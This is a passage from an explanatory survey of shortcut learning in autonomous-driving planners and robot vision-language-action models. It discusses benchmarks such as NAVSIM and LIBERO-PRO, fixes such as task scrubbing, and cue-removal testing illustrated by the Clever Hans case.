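Nguyen and colleagues blamed two design choices. The car received only one point at a time, which isn't enough to tell whether the route involves a lane change or a turn. The point also entered the network late, after most of the processing of the scene, and dominated the output. Moving it to an earlier stage raised the driving score from 34.1 to 40.7 on Longest6, a test with long routes, and from 84.9 to 87.3 on Bench2Drive, which has short ones. They then supplied the previous, current and next points together. This raised the Bench2Drive score by another two, but the gain on Longest6 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

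The new car committed fewer infractions overall but strayed from its route more often, because it no longer snapped back to the points. This supports the explanation by Jaeger and colleagues, since weakening the habit also weakened the recovery that came with it. The fix therefore also had a drawback under the contest's own rules. A larger version of the car later scored 95 on Bench2Drive.

Other recent work suggests that route points are only one of several such cues in CARLA. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, so that they could move, add or remove a single object and see how the plan changed. They found several biases and argued that researchers should work on more varied training data. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent driving models on altered versions of familiar CARLA scenarios and reported widespread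 overfitting and shortcut learning.

### When the car's own speed is enough

Many researchers test driving systems on recordings of people driving. The system receives the camera images from one moment and plans the next few seconds, and its score depends on how close the plan is to what the human driver did. Researchers call this open-loop evaluation because the plan never affects what the cameras show next. The term applies whether or not the planner uses its sensors.

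For years, researchers usually tested driving planners on recordings from nuScenes, a dataset designed for tasks such as detecting objects. The planner also received the car's speed and acceleration, which any real car can measure. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the score came from these numbers alone.

An earlier program, AD-MLP, used only the car's motion, including its path over the previous few seconds, and matched the best planners. Li and colleagues removed the past path because a human driver had produced it, and called the result Ego-MLP. This small network receives the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, and a command to go left, right or straight. It is a cue-only baseline, meaning an entrant that receives the suspected cue but not the information the task should require. The table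 compares it with two leading camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, averaged over plans for one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Inputs | Distance from the human's path | Plans that hit something | Plans that cross the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
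| VAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Blank images and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP | Own motion | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the same speed | Own motion | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

A network with no view of its surroundings planned paths closer to the human driver's than both camera-based planners did. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the data was driving straight ahead, where a planner can usually do well by continuing as before.

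The car's motion also reveals some of what the driver has seen. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the driver has started to brake for a red light, slowing by 1 metre per second every second. In three seconds the car will cover 10 × 3 − ½ × 1 × 3² = 25.5 metres. A planner given only the speed predicts 30 metres, while one also given the acceleration predicts the correct distance without detecting the light, because the driver has already reacted to it.

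The test with blank images supports this account, because the researchers used the same trained network and changed only the pictures. VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its plans moved only 9 cm further from the human driver's. The collision rate did rise by more than half, so the cameras had contributed something. When Li and colleagues gave VAD a false speed, either half or one and a half times the true one, its error grew to more than 3 metres. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because any sensible planner has to take the car's speed into account, and a person with a broken speedometer might make similar mistakes at first.

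The last column of the table shows the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, a measure that Li and colleagues added. Ego-MLP did worse on it than either planner that had both cameras and motion data. The measure also has a limitation, because a planner that treats the car as stationary will plan to stay put, and such a plan seldom crosses the edge.

A planner could score worse on the usual averages after learning to recognise the road map. When the researchers trained a simple camera-based planner to do this, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% in straight driving. The overall collision rate got worse because turns made up only 13% of the scenes.

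### Harder scenes in NAVSIM

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a replacement that also uses recorded drives, with three main changes. First, to remove easy scenes, the organisers ran a dummy planner that kept the same speed and direction, and dropped every scene in which it scored above 80%. They also dropped scenes in which the human driver scored below 80%, often because of labelling errors. The dummy's average score fell from 79% to 22%, while the human's rose from 91% to 95%.

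NAVSIM also takes the left, right or straight command from the layout of the lanes rather than from the human driver's path. In nuScenes, the command usually came from where the driver ended up a few seconds later, so it contained part of the answer.

The third change was to the scoring. A planner no longer has to copy the human. Instead, a simple simulation moves the car along the planned path for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

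score = *C* × *R* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*K*) / 12.

*C* is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a fixed object and 1 otherwise. *R* is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it doesn't. *P* is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, *T* is 1 if it keeps a safe time gap from other vehicles, and *K* is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A plan that leaves the road therefore scores 0, however close it is to the human's. A safe, smooth plan that covers 60% of the possible distance scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83.

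In these scenes, a network that knew only the car's motion and the command scored 65.6 out of 100, while planners with cameras or other sensors scored 83 to 84. Sensors therefore improved scores much more than they had on nuScenes. The network without cameras still scored three times as high as the dummy, because the organisers had removed scenes that a planner could solve by keeping a constant speed, but not scenes where the car's acceleration gave away the answer. NAVSIM's first contest, in 2024, attracted 143 teams.

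A four-second plan that starts from the human driver's exact position can't show whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second test stage for NAVSIM's next version. They reconstructed each scene in 3D and created images from other places the car might have reached, up to two metres to either side. The planner plans again from these images, and the results from those closest to where its first plan ended count most. The surrounding cars also react to the planner's car. In a comparison of 83 planners, the two-stage scores explained about 80% of the variation in scores from a full simulation, compared with about 70% for a single stage.

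### Driving from memory

The strongest challenge to both versions came in August 2026. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the current scene view of DrivoR, a good camera-based planner, with stored impressions from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place. These could include information about the road, the crossings and how busy the place usually was, but not about the traffic or the lights at that moment. The planner still received the car's speed and a driving command, and in NAVSIM its acceleration as well.

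| Test | Cameras | Memories of earlier drives | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, with added vehicles | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

In NAVSIM, the planner scored almost as well without seeing the traffic. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which it had stopped at a red light or a crossing, and in most of them the car was already braking when the scene began. The memory supplied the crossing ahead, and the planner continued to brake. It also drove more cautiously than the version with cameras, but this barely lowered its score, because its progress fell by four points and progress counts for only five twelfths of the total.

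The results were different in Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA. The car starts from a standstill, so the planner can't infer anything from its initial speed, and it has to keep reacting over a route of about 150 metres. The planner with memories completed only 21 of 220 routes without an infraction. Those 21 included all five routes in which another car merges from a slip road, where slowing down before every merge was enough.

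A drive can be long without requiring a planner to pay attention to traffic. HUGSIM's drives lasted up to 56 seconds, but they came from 12 mostly straight routes, and the planner with memories did nearly as well as the one with cameras. In RealEngine, where the organisers insert vehicles that were not in the recording, the planner with memories did worse than the one with neither memories nor cameras, although that comparison covers only 21 scenes.

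As with the sightless robots in Habitat, a planner can score high without being able to respond to traffic, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it has that ability. DrivoR may still respond to traffic when it has cameras. Löwens and colleagues also checked whether camera-based planners had memorised the test locations. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested DrivoR there, its score rose slightly.

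NAVSIM has another weakness besides the car's motion. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) traces it to how the score is built. The older test, nuScenes, is still in use. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), which tries to make planners depend less on the car's motion, uses nuScenes as its main benchmark, with NAVSIM and Bench2Drive as supplements.

By November 2026, a planner called DriveSTA had scored 95.14 on the first version of NAVSIM, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026). Human drivers scored 94.8, but nearly all the points they lost were for progress, so a planner can outscore them by driving a little further in four seconds. In HUGSIM, where its decisions determined its next inputs, DriveSTA completed 55% of the route on average.

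## Robot arms that act on the wrong part of the scene

A vision-language-action model is meant to choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. But it can learn to act on an irrelevant detail, such as the camera angle, much as the driving planners learned to rely on the car's own motion.

### Learning from demonstrations

To train a vision-language-action model, people usually steer a robot through each task many times by remote control. A computer records the camera images and the arm's movements, and someone adds an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Training then adjusts the model until its movements closely match the person's. Most of these models start from a network already trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, which developers hope will help the robot follow new instructions and recognise new objects. But training on the demonstrations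 rewards only matching movements, so a model is not penalised for ignoring the instruction if it can get the movement right without it.

The most common test is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm handles household objects. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and most published scores cover four sets of ten tasks. The model usually attempts each task 50 times, and a program checks whether the objects end up where they should.

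Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test uses the same tasks as training. The objects, surroundings and instructions are identical, and the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. A robot could therefore score highly by repeating the movements it was shown.

Research groups run these tests on their own computers and publish the results. Our knowledge of shortcuts in these models comes from such benchmarks and from laboratory trials on real arms, not from organised competitions.

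### Two tasks and two cameras

Suppose a laboratory records 200 demonstrations at a table with a cup and a can on it.

| Demonstrations | Instruction | Camera | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | "Pick up the cup" | Left | Reach for the cup |
| 100 | "Pick up the can" | Right | Reach for the can |

A model could learn to reach for the object named in the instruction, or it could learn to reach for the cup when the camera is on the left and the can when the camera is on the right. Both rules fit all 200 demonstrations and score 100% in a test with the same pairings of object and camera position. If someone asks for the cup while filming from the right, a model that learned the camera rule will reach for the can.

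If 20 demonstrations of picking up the cup, filmed from the right, are added, the instruction rule fits all 220 demonstrations, but the camera rule fits only 200. Training is then more likely to produce an arm that follows the instruction.

With the original 200, the camera rule may even be easier to learn, because moving the camera changes almost the whole image, while the two instructions differ by one word. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks tend to learn the larger difference first.

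### Diversity and fragmentation

Xing and colleagues examined whether real training data has this problem. They studied 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. To measure how varied a sub-dataset is, they used a pretrained network to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, and calculated

diversity = 1 / average of e^(−*t* × *d*²),

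where *d* is the distance between two images' lists, the average covers pairs of images from the same sub-dataset, and *t* was set to 20. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1, the lowest possible value. If *d*² is 0.1 for every pair, it is e² ≈ 7.4, and if *d*² is 0.5, it is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The same formula gives the disparity between sub-datasets if the two images in each pair come from different ones. A collection is fragmented when disparity is high compared with diversity, so that each sub-dataset forms a tight cluster far from the others.

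The robot data was far less diverse than the image datasets used to train vision models, and its sub-datasets barely overlapped. In such data, the look of the room indicates which laboratory made a recording, and therefore which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on this data to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appeared only in a different sub-dataset.

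They also worked out how strongly an irrelevant factor *v*, such as the camera position, is tied to a relevant one *u*, such as the task. For two equally large sub-datasets that have no tasks or camera positions in common,

strength of the tie = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)) = 4 / (*C* + 4).

*H* is entropy, which measures variety in bits, and *I* is the information the two factors share. *C* is the sum of the entropies of both factors within each sub-dataset. The cup and can data has one task and one camera position in each half, so *C* is 0 and the tie has its maximum strength of 1. If each half instead had four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions, each of the four entropies would be 2 bits, so *C* would be 8 and the strength would be 1/3.

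This result slightly overstates how much variety helps. In the second case the camera position still identifies which half a demonstration belongs to, so the shared information remains one bit. Variety only makes that bit a smaller share of the total. Overlap does reduce the shared information. If half the demonstrations from each camera showed a third object, the shared information would fall to half a bit and the strength of the tie would fall from 1 to 0.4.

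Experiments in LIBERO supported both ideas. Xing and colleagues trained three policies on pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera positions and object positions, then tested them with the camera positions from one sub-dataset and the object positions from the other. Widening each range of camera positions, or moving the two ranges closer together, made the policies less likely to do the wrong task. With enough variety, policies that had relied entirely on the shortcut began to succeed. They usually stopped doing the wrong task before they learned the right one.

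More variety can also make a shortcut worse. The researchers raised the number of camera positions from two to ten by giving every task its own, so each position identified a single task. The success rate of a small model called MiniVLA then fell to zero in the swapped tests.

The robot mentioned earlier followed the camera position and ignored its instruction. It was a real arm running π0, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. Xing and colleagues tried two changes to its training data.

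| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each with its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The shortcut score is a person's rating of how much the robot tended to do the wrong task. The third object worked best, even though nobody had recorded the missing combinations of camera and object. Some of the gain could come from having more demonstrations, but extra data of the wrong kind had made MiniVLA worse. In another test, the researchers edited the images to swap objects between scenes, and the shortcut score on the real arm fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

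These experiments show that fragmented data can produce shortcuts, but not which cues the policies trained on the full collection rely on. Xing and colleagues name this as a limitation.

### LIBERO with one thing changed

Two benchmarks published in October 2025 test what high LIBERO scores mean. LIBERO-PRO, by Zhou and colleagues, changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard. The table shows success rates, averaged over the four sets of tasks, for the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

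| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Positions of objects | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The first two changes leave every object where it was, so a robot that repeats its training movements still succeeds. OpenVLA averages 52% overall, although it never succeeded when an object moved or the task changed.

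Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, and the gripper closed on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a random string of letters. These are individual examples, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each happened.

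The scores of zero on changed tasks may be partly due to the test software. Singh and Kanjilal found that the software takes the instruction from a file name that does not change with the task. Unless a research group corrects this, the robot is told to do the old task but scored on the new one. They couldn't determine which leaderboard entries this affects. In an independent rerun of π0.5 that they cite, the success rate on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once the robot received the right instruction.

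In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made more kinds of change and graded them by difficulty. Their benchmark has 10,030 test tasks. The table shows results for three of the ten models they examined while developing the benchmark.

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Camera position | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37% | 7% | 50% |
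| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 59% |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| Image noise | 77% | 79% | 25% |
| Layout of objects | 77% | 70% | 34% |

Rewording the instructions does little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, because the model hardly uses them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate barely changed on the tasks that involve picking out one of several objects, and fell sharply only on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it almost always failed and tended to go for the original one.

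Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 56% to 93% in tests with changed camera positions, but only from 22% to 30% in tests with changed starting poses.

### Scores since then

Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a policy to predict a summary of the next few moments that leaves out details such as lighting and camera angle. Their paper, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026), reported an average of 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus. The same underlying model reached only 38.2% when trained on the same varied images without this prediction, so the images alone do not explain the result.

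The 69.1% covers only four of the seven kinds of change (camera, lighting, background and noise) and only models without a camera on the wrist. The best rival under those conditions averaged 57.7%. A wrist camera makes the test much easier, because its close view changes little when someone moves the outside camera or dims the lights. OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera had already averaged 79% on the same four changes in Fei and colleagues' results.

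By November 2026, scores on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark were much higher. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reported 94.6% in *CogACT2*, and 99.4% on the original LIBERO. LIBERO-Plus scores are hard to compare because some models were trained on the benchmark's variations and others were not. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates the two groups for this reason.

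LIBERO-PRO remains harder. CogACT2 scored 63.2% on it, excluding changes to the surroundings. Singh and Kanjilal's model, RageVLA, averaged 69% with the same exclusion and 72% over all five changes. On the two hardest changes, positions and tasks, the best average on the original leaderboard was 11%. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) raised it to 45% in October, and RageVLA raised it to about 55% in November.

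RageVLA was trained on about 132,000 simulated demonstrations in which nearly every object had been moved, and it has a separate component that lists the objects and their positions. To check that it uses this list, Singh and Kanjilal gave it the wrong positions but left the camera images unchanged. Its success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in LIBERO's original layouts, where repeating a memorised movement would have worked. When RageVLA had the correct positions, π0.5 did slightly better than it in the original layouts. But when the object had been moved 28 cm along one side of the table, π0.5 succeeded in only 10.5% of trials, compared with 86.5% for RageVLA.

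### Following the scene or remembering a place

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) names two shortcuts that may make an arm return to an object's old position. In the scene shortcut, the arm recognises the scene and repeats the task it learned there, whatever the instruction. In the instruction shortcut, the instruction leads the arm to the place where the named object stood in training.

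Moving the object does not separate the two, because both send the arm to the same place. Asking for a different object in a familiar scene does. Suppose that in training the soup stood on the left in the soup scene, and the butter stood at the back in the butter scene. A tester sets up the soup scene, which also has butter on the right, and asks for the butter. The gripper's first grasp then shows what guided it:

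- on the left, the scene;
- at the back, the place remembered from the instruction;
- on the right, the butter itself.

Zhang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on six models. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA acted on the current scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. The instruction did affect these three models' movements, but it served more to select a location than to identify an object to look for.

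π0.5 was an odd case, because its internal signals showed that it could often locate the moved object. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the part of the network that processes the word for it shifted its focus to the bottle's new position. But in most trials with moved objects, the arm still went to the old place.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements in two ways. The network can combine the object's name with the image and use the result to choose a movement, or it can use the instruction directly without going through the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked each connection in turn, in 200 trials with moved objects. The gripper went to the right object in 29 trials with nothing blocked, 0 with the connection through the image blocked, and 64 with the direct connection blocked. In the original layouts, blocking the direct connection made almost no difference, and the gripper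 went to the right object in 199 of 200 trials. Ordinary LIBERO trials could not have revealed the conflict, because in those trials both connections direct the gripper to the same place.

The researchers used this finding to correct the model without retraining it. At each step they calculate

new movement = *v* + *a* × *g* − *b* × *r*,

where *v* is the model's usual output, *g* is the contribution of the connection through the image, *r* is the contribution of the direct connection, *a* is 5 and *b* is 1. In LIBERO-PRO's moved-object test for the Object tasks, the success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO it fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction helped a great deal with milk, where correct first grasps went from 0 to 46 out of 50, but not with barbecue sauce, which the network could not reliably locate in the first place.

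### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method called task scrubbing for policies that follow visual cues instead of the instruction. During training, they attach a small extra network that tries to tell from the image features alone which task the robot is doing. The total error to be reduced is

error = action error + *w* × task-guessing error,

where *w* sets the strength of the method. The extra network learns to guess the task. A reversed training signal changes the image-processing part of the policy in the opposite direction, so that guessing becomes harder. The image features that identify the task therefore keep shifting, while the instruction stays the same, and the policy comes to rely on the instruction.

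The method leaves the cue in place. After training, a simple program could still identify the task from the image features. Those features had only been too unstable during training to be the easiest signal to rely on.

Gerigk and colleagues trained each policy on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, and tested it with the cues swapped. The table shows how often the robot succeeded and how often it attempted the wrong task, before and after scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 is a version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language network.

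| Test and cue | Model | Success | Wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, camera angle | SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| LIBERO, camera angle | π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| LIBERO, camera angle | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| RoboTwin simulator, background | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% |
| RoboTwin simulator, background | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% |
| Real robot, cup colour and a towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% |
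| Real robot, cup colour and a towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

On the real robot, the policy had to put a cup on the left or right target. In training, the cup that went on the left target was always purple, with a blue towel in the background, and the cup that went on the right was green, with no towel. The improvement on this task is large, but each result comes from one training run and 40 trials with the cues swapped.

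Scrubbing was less reliable for π0.5. In LIBERO it worked in two of three training runs, and in the third the robot still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time. Scrubbing also lowered π0.5's success rate with the original pairings, from 66% to 45% in LIBERO and from 97% to 57% in RoboTwin.

Another weakness is that Gerigk and colleagues picked *w* for each model and setting by checking which value worked best with swapped cues. A developer who does not know the misleading cue could not do this, and how to set *w* without such tests is still an open problem. The method has also been tried only with two tasks at a time.

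Task scrubbing may not help with the instruction shortcut, because a policy can rely heavily on the instruction and still go to a memorized location. Gerigk and colleagues did not test task scrubbing on moved objects. Zhang and colleagues tested a different method on moved objects, one that strengthens the effect of the whole instruction on π0.5. With the soup moved, correct first grasps fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the others landed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

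The same model can take different shortcuts after different training. π0 followed the camera angle in Gerigk and colleagues' tests but followed the instruction in Zhang and colleagues' tests. SmolVLA ignored the camera angle but followed the scene. One likely reason is that Gerigk and colleagues trained on only two tasks with a strong visual cue, whereas Zhang and colleagues used released models trained on the wider range of LIBERO tasks. Developers can't assume that a model that avoids one shortcut will avoid another.

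### Shortcut or weak generalisation

A lower score under changed conditions does not by itself prove that a policy was using a shortcut. When Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose, π0's success rate fell from 94% to 7%. The policy may have used the pose as a cue to which movement came next, or it may never have learned to move from an unfamiliar position, and either would produce the same success rate.

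The kind of mistake a policy makes is better evidence of a shortcut. A policy that has learned to choose its task from the camera angle should do the wrong task competently when the angle is swapped, while one that generalises poorly to the new view should fumble. Kim and colleagues found the first pattern in their basic model, which never did the right task under swapped views and had a shortcut score of 0.73 out of 1. SmolVLA showed the second pattern in LIBERO. Before scrubbing, it succeeded in only 10% of trials with swapped camera angles but never went for the wrong object, so its failures look like weak generalisation.

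Some failures come from the test setup rather than the policy. LIBERO-PRO swaps objects and, in a separate test, moves them by set distances. Singh and Kanjilal found that a 35 cm shift in one direction puts the object out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks, and a shift in the other direction puts the basket meant to receive it off the table in four.

A steady score can also be misleading, as OpenVLA-OFT's was when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. A robot that fails may still have the skill the task needs. π0.5's success rate on moved objects more than doubled without retraining, so it could already carry out the movement in the new place for some objects.

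Going straight to a remembered place is sensible in a factory where the same part always lies in the same tray. It is a shortcut for these models because developers present them as general-purpose robot controllers, and in a kitchen the salad dressing will not always be in the same spot.

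## How shortcuts are discovered

A robot can do worse under changed conditions even if it never used a shortcut, so a tester has to isolate the suspected cue from other factors that could affect the result. Psychologists in Berlin faced the same problem in 1904 with a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

The horse Clever Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, such as seven taps for three plus four. According to the course provider FutureLearn, he was right almost 90% of the time. A commission that included two zoologists, a horse trainer and a circus manager found no trickery, then passed the investigation to Oskar Pfungst, a young psychologist.

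In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes first testing whether the horse could answer without help. He showed Hans number cards that nobody present could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. To test addition, the horse's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

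Pfungst alternated between the two kinds of trial, so tiredness could not explain the difference. He also learned that nobody nearby should know the answer. In a test of calendar dates, Hans got four of 14 right, and the horse's keeper, who was present, had known those four answers.

Hans evidently depended on a person who knew the answer, but these trials did not reveal the signal. He answered just as well when the questioner never spoke the question, so the signal had to come while he was tapping. Pfungst then put blinkers on the horse. The table shows how often Hans was right.

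| Could Hans see the questioner? | Large blinkers | Small blinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89% of 56 trials | 82% of 44 trials |
| No | 6% of 35 trials | 24% of 25 trials |
| Unclear | 18% of 11 trials | 72% of 39 trials |

The large blinkers gave a clear result. Discomfort could not explain Hans's failures, because he wore the same blinkers when he could see the questioner and answered correctly. With the small blinkers, he kept trying to look round the edge, and in more than a third of the trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. If Pfungst had counted the unclear trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, the horse would have been right in 34 out of 64 (53%) and would have seemed not to rely on sight. A tester who only partly removes a cue can miss a shortcut in the same way.

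Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst then made the movements deliberately to confirm the explanation. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Another 26 trials of this kind had similar results.

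Von Osten had also run a cue-removal experiment. He believed that Hans could hear his unspoken thoughts, so he tried blocking the sound, for example with ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong with the sound supposedly blocked and all 28 right otherwise. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans gave some correct answers even with the sound blocked. Pfungst attributed the original result to autosuggestion, meaning that von Osten's expectations had affected his own movements. A person who starts a robot or judges its success could also influence a trial, so it helps if they do not know which result to expect.

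### Moving the lamp

In a cue-removal test, the tester repeats trials with the suspected cue removed, moved or reversed and everything else unchanged. The robot that drives towards a lamp at the exit of a maze is a simple case:

1. Run 20 trials with the lamp at the exit and 20 with the lamp in a dead end, in random order.
2. Keep the walls, starting point, time limit and battery charge the same.
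3. Record whether the robot gets out and, if it doesn't, where it ends up.

Suppose a robot gets out in 19 of 20 trials when a lamp is at the exit, but in only 4 of 20 when the lamp is moved. Its success rate falls from 95% to 20%.

Another 40 trials would probably give slightly different numbers, so the tester also needs a range of plausible values. The simplest formula for this is unreliable when a success rate is close to 0 or 1. For such cases, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as

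(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 76% to 99% for 19 successes in 20 trials, and 8% to 42% for 4 in 20.

A standard method combines these into an interval for the difference. If *L* and *U* are the lower and upper ends of each interval, with 1 for the lamp at the exit and 2 for the lamp moved, then

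lower end = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √[(*p*₁ − *L*₁)² + (*U*₂ − *p*₂)²] = 0.75 − √[(0.95 − 0.764)² + (0.416 − 0.20)²] ≈ 0.46

upper end = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + √[(*U*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *L*₂)²] = 0.75 + √[(0.991 − 0.95)² + (0.20 − 0.081)²] ≈ 0.88.

Moving the lamp therefore lowers the success rate by somewhere between 46 and 88 points. Even the lower figure is a large effect.

With only three trials of each kind, the same robot might get out three times with the lamp at the exit and once with it moved. The difference is still 67 points, but its interval runs from −6 to 94, so the lamp may have no effect at all. Three trials could mislead the tester in either direction:

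- Suppose a lamp follower's true success rates are 95% and 20%. It has about a 10% chance of getting out at least twice in three trials with the lamp moved, which would suggest that it does not need the lamp.
- Suppose another robot ignores the lamp and gets out 60% of the time. It has about a 10% chance of getting out at least two more times with the lamp at the exit than with it moved, which would make it look like a lamp follower.

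Twenty trials of each kind are enough here because the effect is so large, but they are too few for small differences. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives the example of two policies whose success rates differ by 18 points after 20 trials each. The policy with the lower score still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark, uses ten trials per task, which leaves a margin of about 30 points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points.

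These formulas assume that trials are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. If the tester ran all the trials with the lamp at the exit first, a worn wheel could account for part of the later drop in performance. Mixing the two kinds of trial, as Pfungst did, makes this less likely.

### Why a reversed cue reveals more

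Switching the lamp off is easier than moving it, but the result is harder to interpret. If the robot fails in the dark, it may have been following the lamp, or its camera may have needed the light to see the walls. Moving the lamp to a dead end keeps the maze lit. A robot that follows the lamp should then drive to it, whereas one that can't see the walls properly should get lost in various places. If 15 of the robot's 16 failures end beside the lamp, poor lighting is an unlikely explanation.

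Reversing a cue also distinguishes a robot that uses it as a shortcut from one that is guessing. At a junction with two passages, both robots choose correctly about half the time if the lamp that marks the correct passage is removed. If the lamp is moved to the wrong passage, the robot that follows it almost never chooses correctly, while the guessing robot still does about half the time.

Pfungst's trial with the numbers 13 and 20 had the same advantage. A tired or distracted horse might fail to tap 13, but it would be unlikely to stop exactly when Pfungst raised his head.

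Testing with the lamp off is still worthwhile, because a robot may be able to solve mazes but follow the lamp when it is on. Such a robot would drive into the dead end when the lamp was there and get out when the lamp was off. If it were tested only with the lamp at the dead end, it would seem unable to solve mazes.

The tester can also put an unlit lamp in the dead end and leave the lit one at the exit. If the robot fails in this arrangement too, it may be reacting to an unfamiliar object instead of the light.

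### Answering questions without looking

A cue-only baseline is the reverse of a cue-removal test. It shows how much of the score a system can earn without the intended ability. One example is the driving planner that knew only its own car's motion. The sightless navigation agents in Habitat served a similar purpose.

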